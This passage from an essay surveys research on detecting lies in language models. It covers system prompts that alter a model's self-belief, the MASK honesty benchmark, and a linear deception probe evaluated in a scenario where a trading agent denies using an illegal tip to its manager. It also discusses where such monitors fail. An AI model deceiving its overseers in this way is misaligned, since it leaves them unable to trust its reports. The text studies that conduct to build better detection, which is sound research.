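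A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a false statement may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise without strong evidence or manipulative prompts. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the system prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, a detector that flagged "I am Qwen" as a lie would be wrong.

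They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. The comparison is suggestive, but the two instructions ask for different things. Someone told to pretend may stop when asked, but "You are Qwen" doesn't mention pretending. A better test would check for effects beyond the name, such as whether Gemini plans tasks as if it had Qwen's abilities and limits.

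Smith and colleagues also examine ways round these problems. One is to look for any statement that the model believes to be false, which removes the need to identify its aim. However, the belief still has to be identified, and it is unclear whether an actor's lines should count. Another is to use cases where the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. These are much easier to label, but a detector developed on them might miss deception that the model hasn't put into words, which is the kind developers most need help with. Agents that take real actions offer better evidence, because what they do can conflict with what they say. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues still thought it quite possible that models did not deceive strategically in such natural settings.

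### An honesty benchmark

MASK, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance. One prompt pressures the model to say something false. Other prompts ask about the same fact without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. If the answer given under pressure conflicts with that belief, it counts as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure counts as inaccurate but honest. In the White House scenario, the prompt supplies the fact, and the answer counts as dishonest because it contradicts the prompt.

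This improves on marking answers against the truth. But MASK produces a rate of lying, and researchers would need a separate set of cases known to be lies or honest statements to calculate how often its labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such a set. Their examples give reasons to expect at least two kinds of error, because a conflict between the two answers could come from role-play or from a belief that changed between the prompts.

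Causal-role tests could reduce both. A tester could check whether the belief survives the pressure by giving the secret agent a decision that depends on it, such as whether to change the locks, while the agent is still assuring the President that all is well. If the agent changes the locks, it is still using the information it denies. The tester could check for an aim to mislead by varying what the President knows. An agent trying to deceive him should change tactics on learning that he has already seen the security footage. If it repeats the same denial regardless, the denial looks more like a learned response.

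Even an agent that passed both tests could be playing a part, since a fictional spy would also change the locks and adapt the story. The tester would therefore need a version of the scenario in which the model has good reason to think that the person and the consequences are real. Evidence about mechanism could also help. If the state that represents the breach affects the model's plans in the scenario the same way it does in ordinary work, that would count against treating the whole scene as fiction. The routers that Steele and colleagues found would not be enough, because a story also presents some things as real.

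### A deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one probe on statements made under instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and another on short role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes worked in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading agent that has received an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can deny it.

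The researchers measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and their probe reached between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the setting. They also set the probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

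These low error rates may still be too high for monitoring. Suppose that one response in a thousand is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 responses, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The researchers considered the performance promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

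The figures also depend on the labels being right. The trading agent has a name and an elaborate persona, and Smith and colleagues question whether the model believes the situation is real or thinks it has been told to play a deceptive character. (Chughtai worked on both papers.) If it is playing a character, the probe may be very good at detecting deceptive role-play, but its error rate on real lies is unknown.

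Researchers would first need harder comparisons to justify the word "lie". The probe should give a high score when a model is misleading its manager and a low one when the model reads the same denial aloud in a play, says it sincerely after a prompt has changed its belief, or produces it as a trained reflex. The score should also be low when the model describes somebody else's deception. Passing these comparisons would show only that the information is present. Researchers would next need to change the state the probe reads and see whether the model stops misleading people while keeping its belief about the facts. If the model admits to the inside information and still trades sensibly, the state had some of the effects of an aim to mislead. If it also forgets the tip, the intervention has removed the belief too.

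Whether deception has a single mechanism also affects whether a probe will work on new kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program may have no internal state for that kind of attack, because it finds each move through a separate search of possible continuations. Deception in a language model could likewise be a recognisable pattern of behaviour with no common internal cause. Their definition of belief allows for this, since a system can be predictable as an agent with certain beliefs even if it has no easily accessible representation of them. A probe trained on one kind of lie might then miss another kind.
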